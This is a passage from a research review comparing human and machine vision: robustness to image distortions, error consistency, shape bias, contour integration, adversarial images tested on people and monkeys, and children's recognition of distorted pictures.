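Strength is just as arbitrary. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 human data to put different distortions on one scale. They score each condition by

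(average logit accuracy on distorted pictures − average on undistorted pictures) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of people's logit accuracy on undistorted pictures. Suppose people average 90% on plain pictures, which is a logit of 2.2, and s is 0.5. A distortion that lowers them to 70%, a logit of 0.85, then scores −2.7, whether it is blur or noise.

On this scale, the same nominal step in strength can be mild for one distortion and severe for another. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not score significantly above chance, so nothing useful can come from comparing them with models there. (The 2021 averages had already left out conditions where people scored below 20%. That choice slightly favours people, because it also removes any pictures that only models could recognise.)

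Xu and colleagues found that models usually did better than people on undistorted and lightly distorted images, but people often did better under strong blur. They also found that human accuracy varies less across distortions than model accuracy does. A model can do extremely well on one distortion and very badly on another, so a high average is a poor guide to how it will handle an untested distortion.

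### Multimodal models in 2026

Newer models are starting to overtake people on some of the tests where people still led. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2021 study. Silhouettes were one of the five image sets on which people had led. They reused the answers of the original ten observers, who averaged 71.9%. Thirty-four models scored higher, including 21 of the 23 commercial multimodal models. GPT-5.5 scored 76.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 78.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 82.3%.

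With only 80 pictures, each model's score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so most individual models' leads over people could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for 21 of the 23 models leading, though they all answered the same 80 pictures and probably share many strengths. Some models may also have trained on the silhouettes, which have been public for years. The older image encoders in the study had an extra advantage, because Athreya and Malladi fitted a simple classifier to each one using other silhouettes but did not do this for the commercial models.

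Higher accuracy also no longer means that a model is more like people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark based on the 2021 study treats higher accuracy as better because people usually scored higher than models, but models now outperform people on some distortions. A model that scores 97% where people score 53% is more robust than people, presumably because it uses information that they don't. In both the LAION-C and silhouette studies, most of the accurate models made noticeably different mistakes from people.

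Recognising a distortion is a different skill from recognising an object through it. *DistortBench* (2026) tested whether 18 models could identify how a picture had been distorted. The best model scored 61.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for the majority answer of several people. The human figures come from only 233 pictures, so the gap between the best model and the majority answer is uncertain.

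## Whether models make human mistakes and use human cues

A model can match people's accuracy on distorted pictures while getting different pictures wrong, or while relying on details that people don't use. Researchers check for the first by comparing which pictures a model and a person get wrong. They check for the second by making pictures in which different cues, such as shape and texture, suggest different answers.

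### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose a person and a model each classify 95 of 100 pictures correctly, and count them as agreeing on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. They agree on all 100 pictures if they miss the same five, but they still agree on 90 if their mistakes don't overlap at all. An agreement of 92% is therefore weak evidence that they tend to make the same mistakes.

Error consistency, or kappa, corrects for this. If two observers have accuracies p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a share

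c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the pictures, which is 90.5% in this example. If they actually agree on a share o, then

κ = (o − c)/(1 − c).

| Mistakes in common, out of five | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 100% | 1 |

Each shared mistake changes kappa by about 0.2 here, so kappa is very noisy when mistakes are rare. That is one reason researchers use distorted pictures, on which people make many mistakes.

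### Why very accurate models score low

Kappa can reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 90. Even if the person misclassifies all ten pictures that the model does, the two still disagree on 20 pictures, and kappa is only 0.41. With the same person, the maximum kappa is 0.13 for a model with 97% accuracy and zero for a perfect model.

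In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues calculated this trade-off for the 17 sets of altered pictures from the 2021 laboratory study. For a given number of correct answers, a model gets the highest average kappa by being right on roughly the pictures that most people get right. They calculated this highest kappa for every possible number of correct answers and averaged the results over the benchmark. The resulting limit on kappa peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

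A model could reach 0.674 even though people average only 0.43 with each other, because each person makes some careless or idiosyncratic mistakes that a model could avoid. For example, suppose several people all miss the same 20 pictures out of 100, and each also misses ten that nobody else does. Any two of them have a kappa of 0.52, but a model that missed only the 20 shared pictures would have a kappa of 0.74 with each person.

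On LAION-C, a test built from distortions that are rare on the web, Li and colleagues found that kappa between people and the tested models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on other pictures. They concluded that the best models succeed by using different strategies from people, and that better performance now indicates "super-human (in other words, less human-like)" vision.

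Their conclusion is plausible, but low kappa is weak evidence for it when models are far more accurate than people. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-G scored 97.2% and the average person 53.1%. With those average accuracies, kappa couldn't exceed about 0.06 even if people missed every picture that EVA-G missed. Kappa is more informative on distortions such as mosaics, where EVA-G and people have similar accuracy.

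### Five sets of pictures and twelve others

In their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues measured kappa on all 17 sets and found two very different patterns. On the five sets where people still did better than models (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blur, and conflicting shape and texture), more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes. Models trained on large datasets were the most accurate and made the most human-like mistakes. On sketches, a few of them, including CLIP, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. These were also the first models whose mistakes were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

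On the other twelve sets, which included noise, low contrast and rotation, a large gap remained. More robust models were no more human-like in their mistakes.

Some of this contrast follows from how kappa is calculated. On the first five sets, improvement brought models closer to human accuracy, which raises the highest kappa they can reach. On the other twelve, where the best models had already passed people, further improvement lowers that maximum. But changes in the maximum can't explain why some data-rich models agreed with people more than with other models on sketches, so the mistakes themselves must have changed too.

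The kind of training data seems to matter more than the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with VGG-16, an older and quite different network trained on the same data. They also compared the ResNet-50 with a second one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs redone in the styles of paintings.

| Test pictures | Kappa, different design, same data | Kappa, same design, different data |
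|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Painting styles | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Restyling the training pictures without adding new objects changed which test pictures the network got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design.

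### CLIP and NoisyStudent

The number of training images doesn't by itself determine how human-like a model's mistakes are. CLIP trained on 400 million images and NoisyStudent on 300 million, but their scores were far apart. Averaged over the 17 sets, CLIP's kappa with people was 0.281, the highest of the 52 models. NoisyStudent's was 0.169, about the same as that of AlexNet, a much older network.

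NoisyStudent was also more accurate than CLIP (82.9% against 70.8%) and well above the human average of 72%. Given its accuracy and the human average, its kappa could still have reached about 0.69, so its higher accuracy can't fully explain the low score.

CLIP learned from web captions, while NoisyStudent learned from labels that another model had generated. To test whether better labels made the difference, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but this did not make its mistakes more human-like. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP did poorly, so CLIP's training method wasn't enough either. They found that the combination of training method and network design mattered, but could not say exactly what made CLIP special.

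### Shape and texture

Kappa shows whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures but not which cues they use. To study cues, researchers combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is

(answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture).

When pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People have a shape bias of about 96%, while standard ImageNet networks mostly follow texture. The measure leaves out answers that match neither cue. If a model sees 100 pictures of cats with elephant texture and answers "cat" on 30, "elephant" on 20 and something else on 50, its shape bias is 60%, even though it recognised the shape in less than a third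 of the pictures.

Shape bias has risen in larger models. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that several newer models had a stronger shape bias than standard networks, although none matched people. ViT-22B, a later vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, reaches 87%. But more training images don't guarantee a high score. A large CLIP model trained on LAION's 2 billion images reaches only 60%.

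Adversarial training also raises shape bias without adding images. Among the five versions of ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested, stronger adversarial training always went with a stronger shape bias. Kappa with people rose from 0.178 for the version without adversarial training to 0.240 for the one with the strongest, although the latter was worse at recognising distorted pictures.

A strong shape bias doesn't ensure human-like mistakes. ViT-22B has a much stronger preference for shape than the large CLIP model, but its mistakes agree slightly less with people's (a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.28).

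### Blurring the picture

Before 2026, the model with the most human-like mistakes was Imagen, which generates pictures from text but can be used as a classifier. It had a kappa of 0.31 and a shape bias of 99%. Some researchers thought these results might be explained by its having learned to generate pictures. That would have supported the theory that human vision also works by modelling how scenes produce images.

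Wolff and colleagues suspected a simpler cause. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. To test this, they shrank the large CLIP model's test pictures to that size and enlarged them again. In a separate test, they blurred the pictures instead. They didn't retrain the model for either test.

| Observer | Kappa with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
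|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk and enlarged | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring closed 60% of the gap between CLIP's kappa and the human average. Shrinking the pictures was enough to put CLIP ahead of Imagen, so Imagen's lead need not come from its ability to generate pictures. Blurring also improved almost all the other models tested, though too much blur made their mistakes less human-like again.

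The blur lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human level, which raised the highest kappa it could reach. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding mistakes at random would lower kappa. The new mistakes must have fallen mostly on pictures that people also found difficult.

A likely reason is that people don't see all the fine detail. The eye's optics blur an image slightly, and early visual processing removes more detail, especially when the image appears for only 200 milliseconds, as it did in the human tests. Wolff and colleagues took an established model of human sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns and calculated which blur matched it best. The best match was about 2.5 pixels, the same amount that had given the highest kappa. Using the sensitivity model itself as a filter gave a kappa of 0.365, almost as high as the best blur.

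They also used an algorithm to search for the best filter. The one it found mainly removed fine detail and gave a kappa of 0.38. That result is less reliable because they fitted the filter to the same pictures and human answers used to test it. The match with human sensitivity is stronger evidence because it comes from separate experiments.

So part of the mismatch between models and people comes from spatial frequency (how fine or coarse the patterns in a picture are), and that part can be fixed without new training data. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on CLIP work mostly through fine detail. However, Wolff and colleagues did not test whether blurring protects a model from attack. They also compared the model only with people who saw the pictures briefly, and people use finer detail when they can look for longer.

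### Joining up broken outlines

People can recognise a drawing of a pan even when most of its outline is missing, because they join fragments that point in the same direction. Vision scientists call this contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 50 people and 1,038 models.

The researchers broke the outlines of 48 everyday objects into fragments and showed between 12% and 100% of the fragments. Half of the people saw short lines that followed the outline, and the other half saw dots, which have no direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people then chose one of 12 objects. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal features, using 120 other fragmented pictures at each percentage. They also tested 621 of the models without fitting a classifier.

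The figures below come from the lines that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results for people and for already trained models. Guessing would give 8%.

| Share of fragments shown | People | Models with a fitted classifier | Models without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

With very few fragments, the models with extra training did as well as people, but people benefited much more from each additional fragment. Unlike the other models without a fitted classifier, GPT-4o scored close to people.

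Training data explained much of the difference between models. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.814 with the number of training images, compared with 0.334 for computation per image. But models started to approach human performance only when they had trained on about 5 billion images.

Larger datasets also made models' use of cues more like people's. Lonnqvist and colleagues define integration bias as accuracy on the lines minus accuracy on the dots. People did much better with lines, and so did models trained on more images, with a correlation of 0.594 between dataset size and integration bias. This is good evidence that models can learn to join up outlines by training on ordinary pictures, without having the ability built into the network. The researchers trained 514 of the models themselves, so they controlled much of the lower end of the range of dataset sizes. At the upper end they relied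 on released models, which also differ in size and training method.

Billions of images may not be necessary if the images are well chosen. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its photographs. It developed an integration bias and a stronger preference for shape than a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, though its accuracy on ordinary colour images was slightly lower.

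They measured accuracy instead of kappa because kappa would have needed many more trials at each level. Their results therefore show that models trained on large amounts of data share a human preference for aligned lines, but not whether these models fail on the same pictures as people.

### Silhouettes and other grouping tasks

Athreya and Malladi did measure shared mistakes in their silhouette test. It was one of four tests of Gestalt grouping, the tendency to organise separate parts into wholes or group similar things together. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.489 on the silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four reached that level:

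| Model | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

The median kappa for the other 30 was about 78% of the human level. Newer models weren't reliably closer to people. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 0.329 and 0.389, well below Opus 4.6, although both were slightly more accurate.

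These scores are uncertain because a model with 77.5% accuracy makes only 18 mistakes on the 80 silhouettes. The top score among 45 models is also likely to be partly luck. Athreya and Malladi describe Opus 4.6 as about as consistent with people as people are with each other, but not more so. That seems right, because a kappa of 0.589 is within the range that individual people reached when compared with the rest of the group.

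The other three tasks show that a model can resemble people on one kind of grouping but not another. In one, models picked the odd one out of three everyday objects, and Athreya and Malladi counted how often the models made the usual human choice. Always choosing the same position would match that choice 39% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 matched it 40.4% of the time, although its mistakes on silhouettes were the most human-like. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 56.2%. When people repeat the test, the usual human choice recurs 86.3% of the time.

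The remaining tasks involved coloured marks like those in charts. Correlations between models' rankings on the four tasks ranged from only 0.15 to 0.62, so one test gives little reason to call a model human-like in general. The companies behind the leading models don't disclose their training data, so these results can't show whether more data produced the four high scores.

Models can also use different cues from people in more natural tasks, such as describing scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared human and machine descriptions and found that current multimodal models can still rely on different parts of a picture than people do.

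### Mild and severe distortions

How human-like a model is depends on how difficult the pictures are, even within a single kind of distortion. Xu and colleagues used their scale of human difficulty to sort the 2021 benchmark's conditions into four groups: almost undistorted, mild, severe and unrecognisable. They compared people with 31 models on 14 of the 17 sets, leaving out the unrecognisable pictures.

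Xu and colleagues combined kappa with a second measure of whether two observers who both misidentify a picture give the same wrong answer. If a person calls a blurred bird an "airplane" and a model calls it a "knife", kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong, but the second measure doesn't. They then divided each model's average score by the score that people had with each other.

Models trained on pictures and text, mostly versions of CLIP, resembled people fairly well on both mild and severe distortions. On mild distortions, older convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On severe distortions, the transformers were more human-like, about level with the CLIP models, while the convolutional networks' kappa fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. On both mild and severe distortions, no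 model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions leave both shape and texture visible, so a network that relies on texture can make the same mistakes as a person who relies on shape. Severe distortions would remove the fine texture and expose the difference. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The comparison doesn't separate network design from training data. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained only on ImageNet, while the CLIP models were trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, with captions. Xu and colleagues also counted EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network, as a transformer. The reversal is still a good reason not to average over all strengths of distortion, because an average would hide it.

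### Which human traits grow with data

More training data makes models more human-like in some ways. Models trained on more images are better at joining up outlines, and their mistakes are more like people's on sketches, silhouettes and the other pictures on which people outperformed models in 2021. Shape bias has also grown in some of the largest models, but training method affects it so strongly that it is hard to say how much of the growth comes from data.

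Overall agreement with human mistakes is a different matter. Geirhos and colleagues found that, across their 52 models, training on more than ImageNet went with a significantly higher kappa. But comparing networks of similar design gives a mixed picture:

| Network | Kappa, ImageNet only | Kappa, more images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.208 | 0.211 (940 million) |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M variant | 0.208 | 0.240 (14 million) |
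| ResNet-101, BiT-M variant | 0.192 | 0.252 (14 million) |
| ViT-B | 0.223 | 0.209 (14 million) |
| ViT-L | 0.222 | 0.206 (14 million) |

Most of these changes are about the size of the difference between two ordinary ResNet-50s in the same study, which scored 0.208 and 0.178 after training on the same photographs. Only the ResNet-101 improved by clearly more than that. All five networks became more accurate on distorted pictures with more data, so accuracy improved much more reliably than agreement with people did.

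The CLIP model that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2021 had a kappa of 0.281. The one that Wolff and colleagues tested was much larger and had trained on about five times as many images, but its kappa was still 0.28. Its accuracy was also higher, at 78% rather than 70.8%, which lowers the maximum possible kappa somewhat, but 0.28 is still far below that limit. Blurring the larger model's test images brought it closer to people than training on the extra 1.6 billion images had.

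## How people fare on images optimised to mislead

Experiments since 2018 show that the small image changes that fool networks also affect people, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. A network could therefore match people on worst-case inputs without being perfectly robust. How far people fall short of perfect robustness is hard to measure, because researchers have to optimise the images against a network and then show them to people.

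### Attacking people through a stand-in

Attacks on networks usually follow the gradient, which nobody can compute for a person. To estimate it by trial and error, an experimenter would have to test each of the 150,528 numbers in a typical colour image. At two seconds a trial, that would take about 84 hours for a single step of an attack that may need hundreds, and changing one number would have no measurable effect anyway. (Random search needs fewer trials, but still far more than anyone would sit through for one picture.)

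Researchers therefore attack a stand-in, a network they hope responds to pictures as people do, and test whether the same attack fools people. Attacks become less effective even when transferred from one network to another. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) optimised images against ten networks at once. Several of the ten classified none of the images correctly, but the attack fooled two networks outside the group only 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the images.

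People presumably differ from the stand-ins much more than those two networks did. An image that misleads a person shows a real weakness, but one that fails may do so because the person is robust or because the stand-in is a poor match. The error rates in these experiments are therefore lower bounds on how often a better attack with the same budget could mislead people. The same limitation applies to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of about 90% human accuracy on CIFAR-10 attacks.

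### A brief look at an altered picture

Elsayed and colleagues asked 38 people to label each picture as one of two classes, either cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random noise. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice. To bring the networks closer to human vision, the team added a layer in front of each one to blur the picture away from its centre, as the eye does.

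A visible pattern might cause errors just by spoiling the picture, so the team also tested the same patterns upside down. The flipped patterns changed the images by the same amount but altered fewer than 1.5% of the two unseen networks' answers. People made more mistakes when the patterns were the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which apparently covers the same 38 people, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Counting each person once for every pair of classes they judged, accuracy was lower with the attack than with the flipped pattern in only 61 of 91 cases.

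Another test used pictures that belonged to neither of the two classes offered, with a slightly larger budget of 40/255. For example, people had to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after the attack had pushed the picture towards "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the class the attack had targeted more often than chance. Damage to the picture can't explain that, because it would favour neither answer.

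Most of the effect disappears when people have more time. With no time limit, they could generally still name the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested 50 people on the cats and dogs without a time limit and found error rates of 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the flipped pattern. They acknowledge that the patterns may have hidden useful parts of the animals, and that this could also explain some of the effect in the brief test.

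### Subtle changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given class.

In the most convincing experiment, the photograph showed neither of the classes that the attack targeted. For example, the attack might push one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people chose which copy looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't simply picking the sharper or less distorted copy.

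Averaged over the four budgets, people made the choice the attack favoured about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the smallest budget, 2/255, they made it 52% of the time. A network not used to create the images made that choice 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people is reliable but tiny, and it isn't a mistake in the usual sense, since people made few errors even at 16/255 when they named the object in a single picture. The experiment does show that people pick up some of the signals that networks rely on. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) supports this with its finding that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give to an adversarial image. Neither result shows that a subtle attack can make an unhurried person misidentify a photograph.

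### Attacks built on robust networks

Elsayed and colleagues used stand-in models without adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared stand-ins with and without it and found a large difference.

The researchers limited each change to an l2 norm of 30, enough to turn 300 pixels from black to white or to change every pixel value by about 20/255. Random noise of this size doesn't stop people from recognising objects, and two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds with no mask afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

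Images built on an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people's answers, but images built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed about 90% of them. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where the figure was 55%. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds barely changed how often the attack disrupted people's answers, so brief viewing is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

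The limit on the size of the image changes and the viewing conditions were the same for both stand-in networks. An experimenter who used only the ordinary network would have wrongly concluded that people are immune to changes of this size.

It is less clear that the people were making mistakes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of l2 size 19. Anyone who then answered "pineapple" would be right. A budget of 30 is large enough for an attack to draw a different animal, so the "wrong" answer may be the best description of some of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this problem by treating the judgement of people with unlimited time as the true label, but Gaziv and colleagues' longest viewing time was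 800 milliseconds.

Keeping the same answer after an image is altered can be an error. Tramèr and colleagues manually edited handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range, and 88% of their attempts led people to read a different digit. They then tested a classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 87%, meaning that it was guaranteed to label 87% of test digits correctly under any change within that limit. It agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images, because it mostly kept giving the original label. Human-like robustness therefore includes changing one's answer when the object has changed, but robust accuracy counts this as an error when the limit is so large.

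### More robust, or only harder to attack?

Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people given enough time resisted their images. People may be more robust than networks, perhaps because feedback connections in the brain correct a mistaken first impression. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to images that an attack on a network without such connections won't produce.

Comparisons at the same budget suggest that people's robustness is real. At 2/255, people followed the attack barely more often than chance, while an unseen network usually followed it. A change of 1/255 to every value, which is nearly always enough to make standard CLIP fail, has an l2 size of only about 1.5. Gaziv and colleagues used a budget 20 times as large to change 90% of people's answers. They also found that misleading people as often as a second robust ResNet-50 took a change about twice as large.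 However, all these comparisons favour people somewhat, because the unseen networks resemble the stand-ins more closely than people do.

The main evidence that people are just harder to attack is that images optimised against better stand-ins for the brain keep producing larger effects. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, showed this most directly by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object recognition system. Each day they showed the monkey images optimised against a network, and each night they retrained the network on the recordings. Changes with an l2 size of 1 shifted the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. The limit on the size of the changes stayed the same, so the likely reason is that the network had become a better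 stand-in. People could hardly detect changes this small. When asked whether an altered picture and its original were identical, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

By the last day, the recording sites were still about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the neurons and the adversarially trained networks could be larger, because Guo and colleagues attacked those networks directly but could attack the neurons only through a stand-in model.

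However, a sensitive neuron doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct errors by combining many neurons, or that monkeys' and people's judgements are also more fragile than they seem. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used subtle image changes to push groups of about ten sites, rather than single sites, towards chosen patterns of activity. The shifts averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses. Their network had predicted even larger and more precise shifts, so it was still an imperfect stand-in for the brain. The study did not test whether the changes affected what the monkeys thought they saw.

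Models that better predict people's responses can also be used to steer their choices. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict individual people's answers to ambiguous handwritten digits. They then paired 18 people in 18 combinations and generated digits meant to look like one number to one person and another number to their partner. When a pair split between the two intended numbers, each person chose the number meant for them about 12 percentage points more often than with digits made without the personal networks. These digits were ambiguous from the start, so the result doesn't show that a personal network could be used to make someone misread a clear picture.

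People are probably much more robust than ordinary classifiers, which fail after very small changes to an image. It is unclear whether people are also more robust than the best adversarially trained classifiers, and a twofold difference measured through an imperfect stand-in is not enough to tell.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might be more robust than networks, including richer visual experience, knowledge of three-dimensional structure and the use of vision for many tasks. To support the first, they cite findings that networks trained on more images resist attacks better. Standard CLIP's failures suggest that training on web photographs alone adds only limited robustness.

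### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to the training images. A network can be a good stand-in for people when changes to those images are small, but it may classify more distant pictures quite differently. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested this with generated pictures that didn't have to stay close to any photograph.

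The researchers trained four robust classifiers on ImageNet, all at a budget of 4/255, and searched for pictures that each pair confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They made the pictures with BigGAN, an image generator whose inputs are 128 numbers and a mixture of classes. The search tried 22 inputs at a time, for up to 500 rounds, and moved towards those that made both classifiers more confident in their conflicting labels. Earlier researchers had changed pixels directly, which often produced unrecognisable patterns when both classifiers were robust. The generator kept the pictures looking like objects, although some were still ambiguous.

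With eight classes, there were 56 ways to assign two different labels to a pair of classifiers. For each assignment and each of the six pairs of classifiers, Reznik and colleagues kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, 1,008 in all. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, so every picture received ten judgements. They chose between the two classifiers' labels and rated their confidence, with no time limit.

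| Compared with individual people's choices | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | chosen to make it disagree with another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | chosen to make two of the others disagree | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | all | 67.3% on average |
| Other individual people | all | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the nine other people | chosen to make a given classifier disagree with another | 85.0% to 86.8% |

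The scores in the top row had to average 50% because each picture tested two of the four classifiers against each other, but individual scores could have differed widely. In a simulation where one classifier's preferences determined the human answers, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. With the real human answers, no classifier stood out, even on the pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

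Each classifier also looks worse on these pictures than it would on others, because they were chosen to expose its particular weaknesses. The same four classifiers agreed with people much more often on pictures chosen to divide the other classifiers. Nobody searched for pictures that would divide the human participants, so comparing about 50% with about 86% exaggerates the general difference between classifiers and people.

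The 17 classifiers that the search did not target allow a fairer comparison with people. The 14-point gap between them and people is good evidence that robust classifiers draw the boundaries between classes differently from people, which fits their low error consistency with people on ordinary distortions. The gap might be smaller on a random set of pictures, because these were chosen to divide robust classifiers and the 17 probably share some weaknesses with the four that were targeted. The 17 agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people.

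Among the 17 classifiers, neither the larger ones nor those more accurate under attack tended to agree more closely with people. The study included none of the networks that Wang and colleagues adversarially trained on a billion web images, so it doesn't show whether much more varied training data would narrow the gap.

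## How much visual experience people need to become robust

Adults recognise many distorted pictures that networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs misclassify. Networks have caught up partly by training on hundreds of times as many images. If people also become robust through more visual experience, young children should be much worse than adults at recognising distorted pictures, because they have seen far less.

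### Children from four to fifteen

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested how well 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults recognized objects in altered pictures. They adapted a laboratory experiment that Geirhos and colleagues had used with adults. They showed each picture for 300 milliseconds instead of 200, let the children point to their answers on a sheet of paper, and made the task a game to keep them interested. One group saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, another saw eidolons (locally scrambled pictures), and a third saw pictures whose shape and texture conflicted.

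The table averages accuracy across the two distortions. "Distorted" is accuracy at the two strongest levels of each, and the last column divides that by accuracy on undistorted pictures. The four networks were among the most robust for their amount of training data.

| Observer | Undistorted | Distorted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4 to 6 | 73.9% | 43.3% | 59% |
| Ages 7 to 9 | 91.1% | 56.1% | 62% |
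| Ages 10 to 12 | 93.4% | 57.0% | 61% |
| Ages 13 to 15 | 95.3% | 64.2% | 67% |
| Adults | 97.3% | 66.9% | 69% |
| ResNeXt, 1.3 million images | 98.8% | 28.1% | 28% |
| BiT-M, 14 million | 99.4% | 51.3% | 52% |
| SWSL, 940 million | 100% | 49.4% | 49% |
| SWAG, 3.6 billion | 100% | 65.9% | 66% |

The youngest children did much better than ResNeXt on distorted pictures, although they did much worse on undistorted ones. Some of their difficulty was with particular objects. They recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but recognised aeroplanes nearly as well as adults did.

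Huber and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that robustness is essentially in place by the age of five. At the strongest level of noise, the youngest group kept 43% of their undistorted accuracy, while adults kept 55%. For eidolons, the figures were 38% and 55%. Only three adults took part in each experiment, so the adult figures are rough too. Still, five-year-olds were much closer to adults than to ResNeXt.

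The children also seemed to recognise objects the way adults do. Their shape bias was already 88% at ages 4 to 6, compared with 97% for adults and at most 57% for the networks. On distorted pictures, error consistency averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between networks and people.

Even younger children can recognise objects from brief, degraded outlines. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, showed 128 children aged 3 to 5 outlines of objects for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with masks before and after. Some outlines were complete, some had distorted contours and some had pieces missing. When choosing between two objects, the four- and five-year-olds beat chance in every condition. The three-year-olds beat chance at every viewing time with complete outlines, but at only one viewing time with each of the other two kinds. Networks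 rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds. The later journal version, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), reports that models matched children only after training on more examples of objects than a child could experience.

### Counting a child's images

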